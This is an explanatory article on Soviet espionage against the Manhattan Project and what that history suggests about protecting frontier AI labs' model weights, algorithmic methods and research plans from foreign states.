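# Espionage against nuclear and advanced weapons programs as a precedent for AI secrecy

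## What weapons programs and AI labs keep secret

Espionage against weapons programs is the covert collection of technical knowledge that another state keeps secret. Its best-known target was the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Soviet agents obtained detailed accounts of the weapon from the project. Later cases involved the hydrogen bomb, missile warheads and combat aircraft, and in some of them the spies worked for an ally of the country they spied on. Since about 2021, this history has come up in debates over whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems could keep their methods from a foreign government determined to get them.

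### What an atomic bomb takes

A nuclear weapon needs a working design and fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Neither material occurs naturally in usable form. Uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a running reactor, and chemists can then extract it. This is easier than separating uranium isotopes, but the radiation is so dangerous that the Americans ran their extraction plant by remote control. The Manhattan Project pursued both materials at once and had a bomb of each kind ready in the summer of 1945.

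Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing fissile material. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) attributes 60 percent of the spending to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, 20 percent to Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), excludes the Air Force's bombers and training, which Ord counts, and puts the shares at 63, 21 and 4 percent. Wellerstein estimates that about 80 percent went to plants for fissile material, and suggests that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one.

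Ord puts the cost of the Manhattan Project up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Spending peaked in 1944 at 0.4 percent of American GDP, and the whole project cost no more than nine days of the American war effort. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, but many more people passed through because turnover was high. Among Hanford's construction workers, for instance, it averaged 20 percent a month. Allowing for turnover, Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended.

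General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had to keep half a million people from revealing its secrets. He relied on compartmentalization, which means giving each worker only the information that the job requires. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Senior scientists talked most freely at Los Alamos, the laboratory that held the design secrets. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought the scientists could not solve hard problems without these meetings.

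Groves also had a counterintelligence force to find and stop foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) draws on the project's official history, which records more than 1,000 investigations of subversion and more than 1,500 cases involving leaks of classified information. A leak can be loose talk that never reaches a foreign government. The harder problem for any such force is insiders who pass on secrets they are authorized to see, since fences and badges don't keep those secrets from them.

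### Five kinds of secret

A weapons program has at least five kinds of secrets: that the weapon can be made at all, which approach works, how the plants run, the weapon's design, and the skill of its people. These differ considerably in how easily they leak and in what a recipient can do with them.

The smallest secret is that a weapon is feasible, and for a time it was among the most valuable. Before August 1945, no government could be sure that a bomb was worth paying for. British scientists estimated in 1941 that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that. Ord likens the choice to an auction in which every bidder pays and the low bidders get nothing. Hiroshima showed every government that enough money would buy a weapon, and the Soviet leadership scaled up its program immediately. Once the United States had used the bomb, no security service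 could have kept this fact secret.

Telling someone which technical approach works can take nearly as few words. A reactor of the 1940s type needs a material that slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and the main candidates were graphite and heavy water, a rare form of water. German physicists tested graphite, got a wrong result (perhaps because their samples were impure) and rejected it. They never found the mistake, and depended instead on a heavy water plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. British physicists made the same error, but their American partners corrected it. A well-placed German spy could have corrected Germany's error with a sentence or two.

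Plant secrets are bulkier, covering the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that turn a known principle into tons of output. They were what the American government most carefully left out when it explained the bomb to the public. The Smyth Report, an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* describes a book almost entirely about physicists, although the harder work was in other fields. The first version did include one operating detail, a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction build up and suppress it. The editors cut the sentence from the second version. According to Ord, Soviet readers then compared the two texts line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

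The standard example of a design secret is implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal inward with explosives. Smyth's report did not mention it. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had not worked on the bomb, wrote a book on the physics behind the report and submitted it in 1946. It was not published until 1948. The son of one of the physicists recalled in a letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly that officials had persuaded the group to remove its discussion of implosion before publication. American law came to put nuclear weapons information in its own category, Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

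The last category is people's skill, much of which is tacit knowledge that they acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. In the case of implosion, Ord doubts that the Americans could have made it work in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. All the scientific work, including Los Alamos, took about 8 percent of the budget, but no country could have found many more elite scientists between the discovery of fission in late 1938 and the end of the war, however much it spent.

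Cost is therefore a poor guide to what is useful for a spy to steal. Ord divides the work into "insight", where a few talented people can make sudden progress, and "grind", where progress comes steadily from money and labor. A spy can steal an insight, but the spy's country must still repeat the grind itself.

### What a frontier AI lab holds

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The main things it has to protect are model weights, algorithmic secrets, research plans and skilled staff.

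Model weights are the numbers that a trained AI model consists of. A lab produces them by processing vast quantities of data on specialized chips. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, calls them the crown jewels of an AI company because they embody everything it has spent on data, computing and method. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which costs far less than training it, and the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

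Model weights have no close equivalent among atomic secrets. Like fissile material, they are expensive to produce and require a very large facility. But weights are a file that a spy can copy, while a state that steals atomic secrets must still build reactors to make plutonium.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running AI models. They are closer to the atomic secrets of route and plant. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A lab with better methods can therefore do the same work with fewer chips. Some methods fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences that an employee could reveal at a party. There seems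 to be no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal.

Stealing weights and stealing techniques also give a thief different things. Stolen weights can be used at once but provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model's answers more useful. A thief who stole it before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every large language model it trained from then on. The thief would also have needed chips, data and engineers. This requirement is an example of absorptive capacity, a recipient's ability to understand and use outside knowledge, which depends on the skills and industry it already has.

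A lab's research plans cover what to try next and what it has already tried and dropped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names research ideas alongside weights as the primary sensitive information in AI. The nearest atomic parallel is the German mistake over graphite. A rival who learned that a lab had spent a year on a promising method and abandoned it could avoid repeating that work, and one who learned that a lab had nearly abandoned a method that later worked could avoid giving up on it too early. Skilled staff carry some of this knowledge in their heads, together with judgment that no document contains. A competitor can gain both by hiring them, which is legal in most circumstances and involves no spying.

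The secret an AI lab is least likely to keep is that a capability is feasible, because the products it sells demonstrate it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. Selling access to a model also allows distillation, in which another model is trained on its outputs and gains some of its abilities without access to its weights.

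### Why the atomic case attracts writers on AI

The atomic bomb is an appealing precedent partly because historians know so much about it. Ord points out that the leading participants grasped its importance from the start, and that all five major powers of the war attempted to build it, making it something of a natural experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues choose the nuclear comparison because nuclear technology, like AI in their view, has both civil and military uses and could cause mass destruction, a danger they think comparisons with electricity or the printing press miss. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Ord thinks spying also directly affects safety. If key ideas reach rivals within two months to two years, as he thinks they did in the atomic case, a leading AI developer would have almost no time to make its system safe before others caught up.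 He grants that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that unusual conditions may have helped it, but he guesses that spying will keep working anyway. He treats the bomb's history as a source of warnings rather than an exact guide to AI.

### Two questions to ask of each case

Whether a program could keep out a determined state is a separate question from how much time the stolen knowledge saved. A determined state is one whose intelligence service will spend years and take real risks to get in. Spies may steal all of a program's files and deliver little that their own scientists can use, or a single fact may save a rival from spending a long time on the wrong approach.

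Answering the second question requires two terms that are easy to confuse. Time saved is how much sooner a state reaches a capability because of stolen information. Lead time is how many months or years the leading program is ahead of the next one. Suppose that country A finishes a new weapon in January 2000, and that country B, working alone, would finish in January 2008. B's agents steal A's drawings, and B finishes in January 2006. The theft saves B two years and cuts A's lead from eight years to six, so A keeps three quarters of its lead.

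Lead time can usually be calculated from known dates. The United States had an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, so the lead was four years. The time saved by espionage is always an estimate, because it depends on when the program would have succeeded without espionage. Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years for the Soviet bomb, which would put an unaided Soviet test in 1950 or 1951, and he adds that nobody can know for sure.

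Much of the uncertainty comes from the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets a project's finishing date. Shortening any other task saves no time. If the stolen drawings spare country B's designers two years of work, but its factory for the weapon's material cannot open before 2008 whatever the designers do, the finished design must wait for the factory. The theft then saves B no time, even though its agents succeeded completely.

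## How Soviet agents penetrated the Manhattan Project, 1941 to 1946

Soviet intelligence obtained its first British atomic secrets in 1941, a year before the US Army took charge of the American bomb program. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) counts at least four Soviet agents who later worked inside Los Alamos. American security officers ran a large and inventive operation and broke up Soviet networks elsewhere in the project, but they caught none of these agents at Los Alamos.

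### The security system

Atomic secrecy began in 1939, when physicists who had fled Europe asked their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. They refused at first, but in 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them to hold such papers back. The Army took over in 1942 and made the rules far stricter, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official account.

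The Army compartmentalized objects as well as people. It handed out plant blueprints in pieces, so that few people saw a whole design. It told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and told plant managers to divide orders for raw materials among several firms. At one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product.

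Los Alamos was remote and fenced, and from late 1943 censors read its mail. Army staff also checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for references to the project. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked American editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or any element on a list that included uranium and plutonium. General Groves had worried that such a request might do more harm than good, presumably because the list itself was a clue. Even so, late in 1943 several Tennessee newspapers quoted a state official about secret work at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war, and the censors had to get the story withdrawn.

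Every employee needed a security clearance, but the project was short of scientists, so its leaders weighed each person's risk against their potential contribution. Groves recalled that speed came first. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. The next month Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared anyway, because he considered him essential.

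The FBI investigated espionage in the country at large, while the War Department covered its own employees and much of the arms industry. In April 1943 the FBI agreed not to investigate anyone connected with the bomb unless military intelligence asked it to. The Army built its own counterintelligence force for the project, with eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena. Some of its agents worked undercover in laboratories and plants. Others served as bodyguards for the leading scientists, which also let them watch Oppenheimer. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

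The scientists complained about compartmentalization. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the uranium bomb by eighteen months, because people who each had half of an idea could not compare what they knew. Groves believed that compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Neither man could test his claim, and both had a stake in the answer. James Franck, another physicist on the project, thought the Army had been right to insist on secrecy but that the project had lost talent and precious time because of it.

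### Keeping out the Axis, the Soviets and Congress

Groves's system had to hide the bomb from Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, and most of the American government. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Energy Department, concludes that security officers succeeded against Germany and Japan but did less well against the Soviet Union, then an ally.

The project's success against Axis spying is hard to credit entirely to good security, because Germany and Japan had both decided that nobody could build a bomb during the war and so had little reason to look for one. Early in 1944 the project's military leaders reported that they had found suspicious signs but no Axis espionage, and the National Counterintelligence Center mentions no later discovery. Ord also concludes that German and Japanese spying seems to have accomplished little, though he warns that information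 on it is scarce. Japan came closest to harming the project by accident, in March 1945, when one of the balloons it released to carry bombs across the Pacific hit a power line and briefly shut down the reactors at Hanford.

Congress worried the project's leaders for a different reason. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein explains that legislators were in one respect a bigger threat to the bomb than any foreign power. They could have shut the program down, whereas Soviet spies had no interest in interfering with it. For most of the war the Army therefore paid for the project with funds that Congress had approved for other military work. By 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, and officials told seven congressional leaders what the money was for. Those seven kept this secret from nearly all their colleagues until the bomb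 was dropped.

If Wellerstein is right, the failure to stop Soviet spying did damage only later and did not endanger what Groves wanted most, a usable bomb before the war ended. This may help explain why Groves accepted security risks for the sake of speed, though he still took Soviet spying seriously enough that his agents spent much of their time looking for it.

### The spies who were caught

The earliest known Soviet operation inside the American project was at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California. In October 1942 a leading West Coast Communist told a party member who worked there to keep his job so that he could learn about the secret work. That employee and others at the laboratory passed information to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. By February 1943 the FBI and Army agents knew that secrets were leaking. The laboratory fired the suspects,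 and the Army drafted those it could and sent them to posts where it could watch them.

In August 1943 Oppenheimer reported that a friend had been acting as a go-between for the Soviets at Berkeley. He refused to name the man until Groves ordered him to, and then identified Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French. The National Counterintelligence Center judged that Chevalier probably passed on nothing secret. Within a year, however, Army agents found that a senior scientist at the laboratory had told Soviet consular officials about reactors and the British scientists who had just arrived, and he too lost his job.

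A Soviet agent with engineering training made contacts at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on reactors. He was evidently Arthur Adams of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, since Klehr and Haynes describe Adams meeting a project chemist there. The FBI learned of the operation in April 1944, after considerable technical information had reached the Soviet consulate in New York. The laboratory dismissed its suspects. Security officers found highly classified papers in the baggage of one of them, a reserve officer whom the Army had posted to northern Canada.

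These cases made the investigators too confident. The project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of information. The Chicago case alone made this doubtful, and by June of that year Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working in New York, was handing secret documents to a Soviet courier.

### The agents who got through

The table lists the best-documented agents who evaded the project's security force. It includes two who spied on British work, which fed into the American program. The dates come mainly from Ord, Klehr and Haynes, and the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951).

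| Agent | Post | Material passed | When passed | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of Britain's secret report on the feasibility of a bomb | September 1941 | Confession to British security, 1964 |
| Melita Norwood | Secretary at a British metals research association | Papers on metals research for the British bomb project | Wartime and after | Notes from a KGB archivist who defected; public in 1999 |
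| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in Britain, New York and Los Alamos | Uranium separation; design of the plutonium bomb | 1941 to 1949 | Decrypted cables, 1949 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Report on the laboratory and its staff; the implosion bomb | From late 1944 | Decrypted cables, by 1950; public in 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Sketches of explosive lens molds; a diagram of the bomb | 1945 | Testimony of his courier, June 1950 |
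| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Unknown | By 1946 | FBI informant, 1954 to 1955; public in 2019 |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of the device that starts the chain reaction | Probably 1945 | Public in 2007, when Russia honored him |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer on the Oak Ridge gaseous diffusion plant | Plant designs | Wartime | Notes from KGB files, public in 2009 |
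| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Report on the project; uranium samples | 1945 | Soviet defector, September 1945 |

A spy could be useful without knowing much physics. Cairncross worked for a minister who received secret war papers, and in September 1941 he sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Ord notes that the Soviets had it about as early as American scientists did. Norwood was also an office worker, with access to papers that her employers had to file.

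Nunn May gained his access as a scientist, working on reactors in Montreal and visiting the Chicago laboratory three times, so he understood some of the problems that the builders of the Hanford reactors had faced. He wrote the Soviets a general report and gave one of their officers small samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, another isotope that can fuel a weapon. He was soon exposed by chance when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with papers that incriminated Nunn May. British authorities arrested him early the next year.

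The Army sent Greenglass, Seborer and Koval to their posts because it was short of soldiers with technical training. Greenglass was a machinist who made molds for explosive lenses, the shaped charges in an implosion bomb. His wife recruited him in November 1944 at the urging of her brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a Soviet spy ring in New York. Greenglass supplied sketches, a list of scientists at Los Alamos and the names of people there who might also spy. His testimony indicates that he learned much more than he needed for his work, which suggests that compartmentalization was weaker in the machine shop than the rules required.

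Rosenberg's wife, Ethel, was Greenglass's sister. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy believed in 1951 that Greenglass was the couple's only connection to atomic secrets. KGB files later showed that Julius had also recruited McNutt, who worked for the company designing the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The plant enriched uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers.

Hall volunteered to spy for the Soviets. He had graduated from Harvard at 18. In the autumn of 1944, when he was 19 and on leave from Los Alamos, he and his friend Saville Sax went looking for a Soviet representative in New York. Background checks were poorly suited to stopping someone who decided to spy only after starting the job.

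The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy added a tenth name, Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who worked on the Canadian reactor at Chalk River. He disappeared behind the Iron Curtain with his family in September 1950. The committee ranked him second to Fuchs. It had no proof that he had passed on anything before he left, but it reasoned that the Soviets now had everything he knew.

### How Fuchs got his clearance

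Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Story of Oscar Seborer* confirms that Fuchs did more damage than any other spy at wartime Los Alamos. Nobody in the United States investigated him before he went there. He was a German Communist who had fled the Nazis and settled in Britain. He joined the British bomb program in May 1941 and soon offered to spy for Soviet intelligence through another exiled German Communist.

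In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed to pool their atomic work, and Britain sent a team of scientists to the United States. British officials assured Groves that their security service had cleared every member. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that the Army accepted this assurance without further inquiry. Fuchs, a member of the team, worked on gaseous diffusion in New York during 1944 and was one of only three Britons with complete access to that research.

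In March 1944 the FBI asked the Army who was in the British team, and the Army sent a list that included Fuchs. In August the Army told the FBI that he was moving to Los Alamos, but it never asked for an investigation, and the FBI had promised in 1943 not to start one without being asked. Fuchs stayed there until June 1946, when he left to return to Britain.

American officials repeated the mistake in 1947. That October, the British wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had replaced the Army, to request clearance for another visit by Fuchs. The commission approved the request on 7 November, four days before he landed in New York, and FBI files contain no sign that it asked for even a name check. The commission's policy was still to trust British and Canadian clearances.

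An inquiry might not have stopped Fuchs in time. In 1944 an American investigator could have discovered that he had a sister in Massachusetts whose husband had belonged to the Communist Party. But the Army might well have cleared him anyway, as it had cleared Oppenheimer, who had a much longer file. By 1947 the evidence was stronger. Fuchs's name was on a list of Communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document, and in the notebook of a suspect in the Canadian spy case. An inquiry then would have had a fair chance of exposing him, but he had already given away the wartime secrets.

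### Volume, numbers and motives

The agents delivered documents in bulk. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb program, wrote in 1944 that the latest batch he had received was about 3,000 pages. Ord cites another Soviet estimate of 10,000 typed pages in total. That was enough to include engineering detail as well as basic ideas.

Very few of the project's workers were spies. Army investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage. Even if a different employee had committed each one, that would have been less than 0.1 percent of the peak workforce of about 125,000. Seven of the nine agents in the table worked on the project in North America, or about one for every 18,000 workers. Other spies may remain unknown, but the number would have to be many times larger for spies to be more than a tiny share of the workforce. A screening system that judged 99.9 percent of the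 staff correctly could therefore still have missed all the spies.

Most of the agents spied out of political conviction. Communism appealed to many students and intellectuals in the 1930s, and Soviet intelligence recruited heavily among them. Its officers found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money, according to Ord, and some sources took offense at attempts to pay them. Fuchs had joined the Communists because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to resist Hitler. He later accepted some money from the main Soviet intelligence service, which became known as the KGB, and said he did so to prove his loyalty. Hall told the Soviets that only their country could be trusted with such a weapon, and that since others would have it anyway, the Soviet Union should at least know how the work was going.

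The wartime alliance made spying easier to justify, because an agent could tell himself that he was helping an ally whom his own government had unfairly left out. The United States was openly sending the Soviet Union weapons, machinery and industrial information to help it fight Germany. It also supplied a small quantity of uranium on request, though officials made sure it was impure. Soviet officials called their stolen documents "Super Lend-Lease", after the American aid program, and flew them out through the same airfield as the aid.

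### How Venona exposed them

For the first five years after Hiroshima, hardly anyone outside Soviet intelligence knew there had been spies at Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Groves's officers had tapped telephones and opened mail without catching any of them. The breakthrough came from Venona, the American effort to read Soviet intelligence cables sent from 1940 to 1948. Soviet clerks enciphered the cables with pages of random numbers, a system that cannot be broken if each page is used only once. But the Soviet printers had duplicated some pages, and American codebreakers used this error to recover parts of the messages years later.

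Decrypted Soviet cables from June to November 1944 described a source with the cover name REST, who had passed on a particular scientific paper. On 29 August 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission sent the FBI a copy of that paper, which Klaus Fuchs had written. The cables also show that Fuchs was spying in the United States a year before June 1945, the National Counterintelligence Center's date for his first handover.

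British investigators knew that Fuchs was a spy, but they needed a confession to convict him, because using the cables in court would have revealed that the Americans could read them. William Skardon, an interrogator from the security service MI5, told Fuchs that he was sure of his guilt, without saying how he knew, and let him think that he might keep his job if he admitted it. Fuchs confessed, and police arrested him on 2 February 1950.

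The FBI traced Fuchs's American courier, Harry Gold, partly from the cables and partly from what Fuchs and his sister told it. Gold had also collected material from Greenglass, so his confession in May led the FBI to Greenglass in June, and by July it had arrested Julius Rosenberg. Soviet intelligence had made a serious error in giving one courier two sources at Los Alamos. If Gold had met only Fuchs, his arrest would not have led directly to anyone else in the laboratory.

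Hall had no connection with Gold. A cable of 12 November 1944 gave his real name and reported that he had handed over an account of Los Alamos, its leading staff and their work. According to a memorandum by the American codebreaking service, AFSA (1950), he and Sax were still free in August 1950 because investigators had no evidence against them except the cables. The FBI questioned both men in 1951, and neither confessed. Hall was never charged, and the public learned of his spying only when the US government released the decrypted cables in 1995.

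### "Perseus" and the fourth spy

In the early 1990s, retired KGB officers published memoirs describing another spy at Los Alamos, a physicist code-named Perseus. Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, lists Perseus as a real but unidentified agent who passed on summaries of 237 research papers in the spring of 1943. Klehr and Haynes say Perseus never existed. In their account, Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive, and gave Perseus a biography that would lead investigators away from Hall.

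The objection is strong. Rhodes's book came out in 1995, the year the United States released the decrypted cables, which show that the cover name given to the mysterious physicist in later versions of the memoirs was Hall's. Disproving Perseus's existence does not show that the 237 summaries were imaginary, because Soviet scientists may have received them from one or more real sources whom nobody has identified.

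Los Alamos also had a fourth, little-known Soviet agent, Oscar Seborer, an electrical engineer from a family of New York Communists. The Army posted him to Oak Ridge and then, in 1944, to Los Alamos, and he was on a team that measured ground shock at the first atomic test in July 1945. He had no security trouble until after the war, when the Navy began to doubt his loyalty because of his Communist associations. He left the United States in July 1951, while the FBI was still looking for the Rosenbergs' friends, and by 1952 he and his brother Stuart had crossed into the Soviet bloc.

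The FBI first heard of Oscar Seborer's spying from Jack Childs, an informant close to the leaders of the American Communist Party. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had been Seborer's link to Soviet intelligence, wrote Childs a note saying that Oscar had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and then burned the note. A microphone in Needleman's office had picked up an earlier conversation in which Needleman spoke of Seborer's time in New Mexico.

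What Seborer gave away remains uncertain. A 1947 KGB message describes a group that matches the Seborer brothers and records that Moscow had hardly used it. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the group may have worked for the GRU before the KGB took it over in 1945, and they cite a medal that Soviet authorities gave Oscar in 1964. The medal is evidence that he was useful, but it doesn't show that he delivered anything as complete as Needleman claimed.

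The FBI could not investigate Seborer freely, because too many questions might have led Needleman to suspect Childs, one of the bureau's best sources on Moscow. The files stayed closed until 2011, and even then the relevant pages were among tens of thousands of others. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015, four years before Klehr and Haynes published his name.

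## How much time the stolen material saved the Soviet bomb, 1943 to 1951

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb program range from none to ten years, and most of the more careful ones fall between one and two years. Russian publications since the 1990s give the dates when the program obtained its uranium, started its reactors and made its plutonium, so researchers can check how much time a stolen document could have saved. For much of the 1940s, the program lacked uranium far more than it lacked information.

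### What Kurchatov learned in 1943

Western secrecy helped to start the Soviet effort. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) describes how the physicist Georgi Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the work had become military and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence, also noticed that the papers had stopped, and told his officers abroad to find out which laboratories were working on uranium. On 11 February 1943 the Soviet leadership set up an atomic project and chose Igor Kurchatov to direct the science.

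The project focused first on uranium-235. The Wilson Center's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), a progress report to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov, lists an installation for separating the isotope among the early tasks and notes that only a draft existed.

Intelligence from Britain and the United States gave Kurchatov a way to build a reactor without separating uranium isotopes. Before the war, the physicists Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a reactor would need slightly enriched uranium, so the Soviets would have had to build a separation plant first. The British material indicated that a reactor could run on natural uranium if it used heavy water to slow the neutrons.

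The stolen papers also contained a hint about plutonium. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov, in an account excerpted by the online library Libmonster, quote a handwritten letter from Kurchatov to a deputy premier, dated 22 March 1943. In it, Kurchatov said he had noticed "fragmentary remarks" about making a bomb from something that forms inside a reactor. He then went back to papers on elements heavier than uranium, which American physicists had published openly in 1940. From these he worked out that one such element, which he called eka-osmium, should split as uranium-235 does. Chemists could extract it from the reactor, so there would be no need to separate uranium isotopes.

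This hint was only a few words long, and it pointed to the route that led to the 1949 bomb. It is hard to judge how long Kurchatov would have taken to find that route without it. The American papers were already in print, and German and British physicists had independently thought of the same route in 1940. But Soviet physicists had not pursued it before the German invasion stopped their research in 1941.

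### Checking for disinformation

Stalin dismissed the first reports of foreign bomb projects as a trick to draw Soviet resources away from the war. Kurchatov took the material more seriously, but he told the government that some of its conclusions looked dubious and others poorly supported. He was surprised, for example, that Western physicists preferred gaseous diffusion to centrifuges for separating uranium. Ord notes that small teams in both countries made centrifuges work after the war, and that the centrifuges proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

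Kurchatov could check some claims against Soviet results. The intelligence confirmed Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak's 1940 discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. His laboratory's count of the neutrons released by each fission agreed with French and American figures. Where there was no Soviet result, his staff had to make the measurement themselves, and few of them knew that a foreign answer existed.

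Checking the stolen material took up part of the time it might have saved. Even so, physicists who know roughly what the answer should be work faster, because they can tell which experiments are worth doing and when one has gone wrong.

By 3 July 1943 Kurchatov had analyzed 237 reports from the United States. Ord credits the same number of summaries to "Perseus", so the papers were evidently real even if the spy was not. According to Shamberg, 55 of the reports dealt with the chemistry of uranium, 32 with heavy water mixtures, 29 with graphite reactors and 29 with gaseous diffusion. Only 10 were about a uranium bomb, and 14 about plutonium and neptunium. At this stage Soviet intelligence was mainly helping with fissile material rather than weapon design.

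### More information than uranium

Kurchatov could do little with the stolen material at first because he had too few people and too little uranium. At the end of April 1944 his laboratory had 74 employees, of whom 25 were scientists. His first reactor would need about 50 tons of very pure uranium, and the mine that opened in 1943 had a target of four tons of uranium salts a year. At that rate, supplying the reactor would have taken more than twelve years. In 1944 and 1945, donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore out of the Pamir Mountains.

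In September 1944 Kurchatov complained to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". He wanted an effort worthy of a great state, which stolen reports could not supply. Hiroshima prompted that effort, and on 20 August 1945 Stalin put Beria in charge of a committee that could give orders to every ministry. The director of the Central Asian uranium mines later recalled Stalin telling him that, on Kurchatov's assurance, a bomb was realistic in about five years if Kurchatov had uranium. By then Kurchatov had access to thousands of pages of American secrets.

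Some of the uranium came from Germany, where a Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in 1945. A plant near Moscow turned part of this into metal for the reactor. Ord cites Kurchatov's estimate that the captured uranium brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. German specialists also helped, and about 300 specialists and skilled workers were in the Soviet Union by the end of 1948. One of them, the chemist Nikolaus Riehl, won the country's highest civilian decoration for his work on pure uranium metal. The Soviets got the uranium and the specialists' help by winning the war, so an estimate of the time saved by espionage has to leave out both.

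### Implosion and the decision to copy

The simplest way to set off a uranium bomb is to fire one piece of uranium into another, as in a gun. Flerov had suggested something similar without help from abroad. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that plutonium made in reactors gives off too many stray neutrons for this method, and had to reorganize its work around implosion. Soviet physicists learned about implosion early in 1945. By October, Soviet intelligence had compiled a description of the American plutonium bomb, largely from material Fuchs had handed over, so Kurchatov's designers did not have to spend time on a plutonium gun.

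The Soviets needed numbers more than sketches. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy describes a Soviet official in New York asking Greenglass for a mathematical formula for the explosive lenses, which he could not supply. When Greenglass's courier later offered to see him again on a trip to meet Fuchs, the courier's superior said it was not worth the trouble.

The government set up a design bureau in April 1946 at a closed town known as Arzamas-16, with Khariton as chief designer. The device that exploded on 29 August 1949 yielded 22 kilotons, equivalent to 22,000 tons of TNT. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, describes it as an exact copy of the American one, built that way because Beria insisted. A copy was attractive because the Americans had already shown that the design would work. Beria did not understand the physics and did not fully trust the physicists, and they knew he could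 send them to a prison camp.

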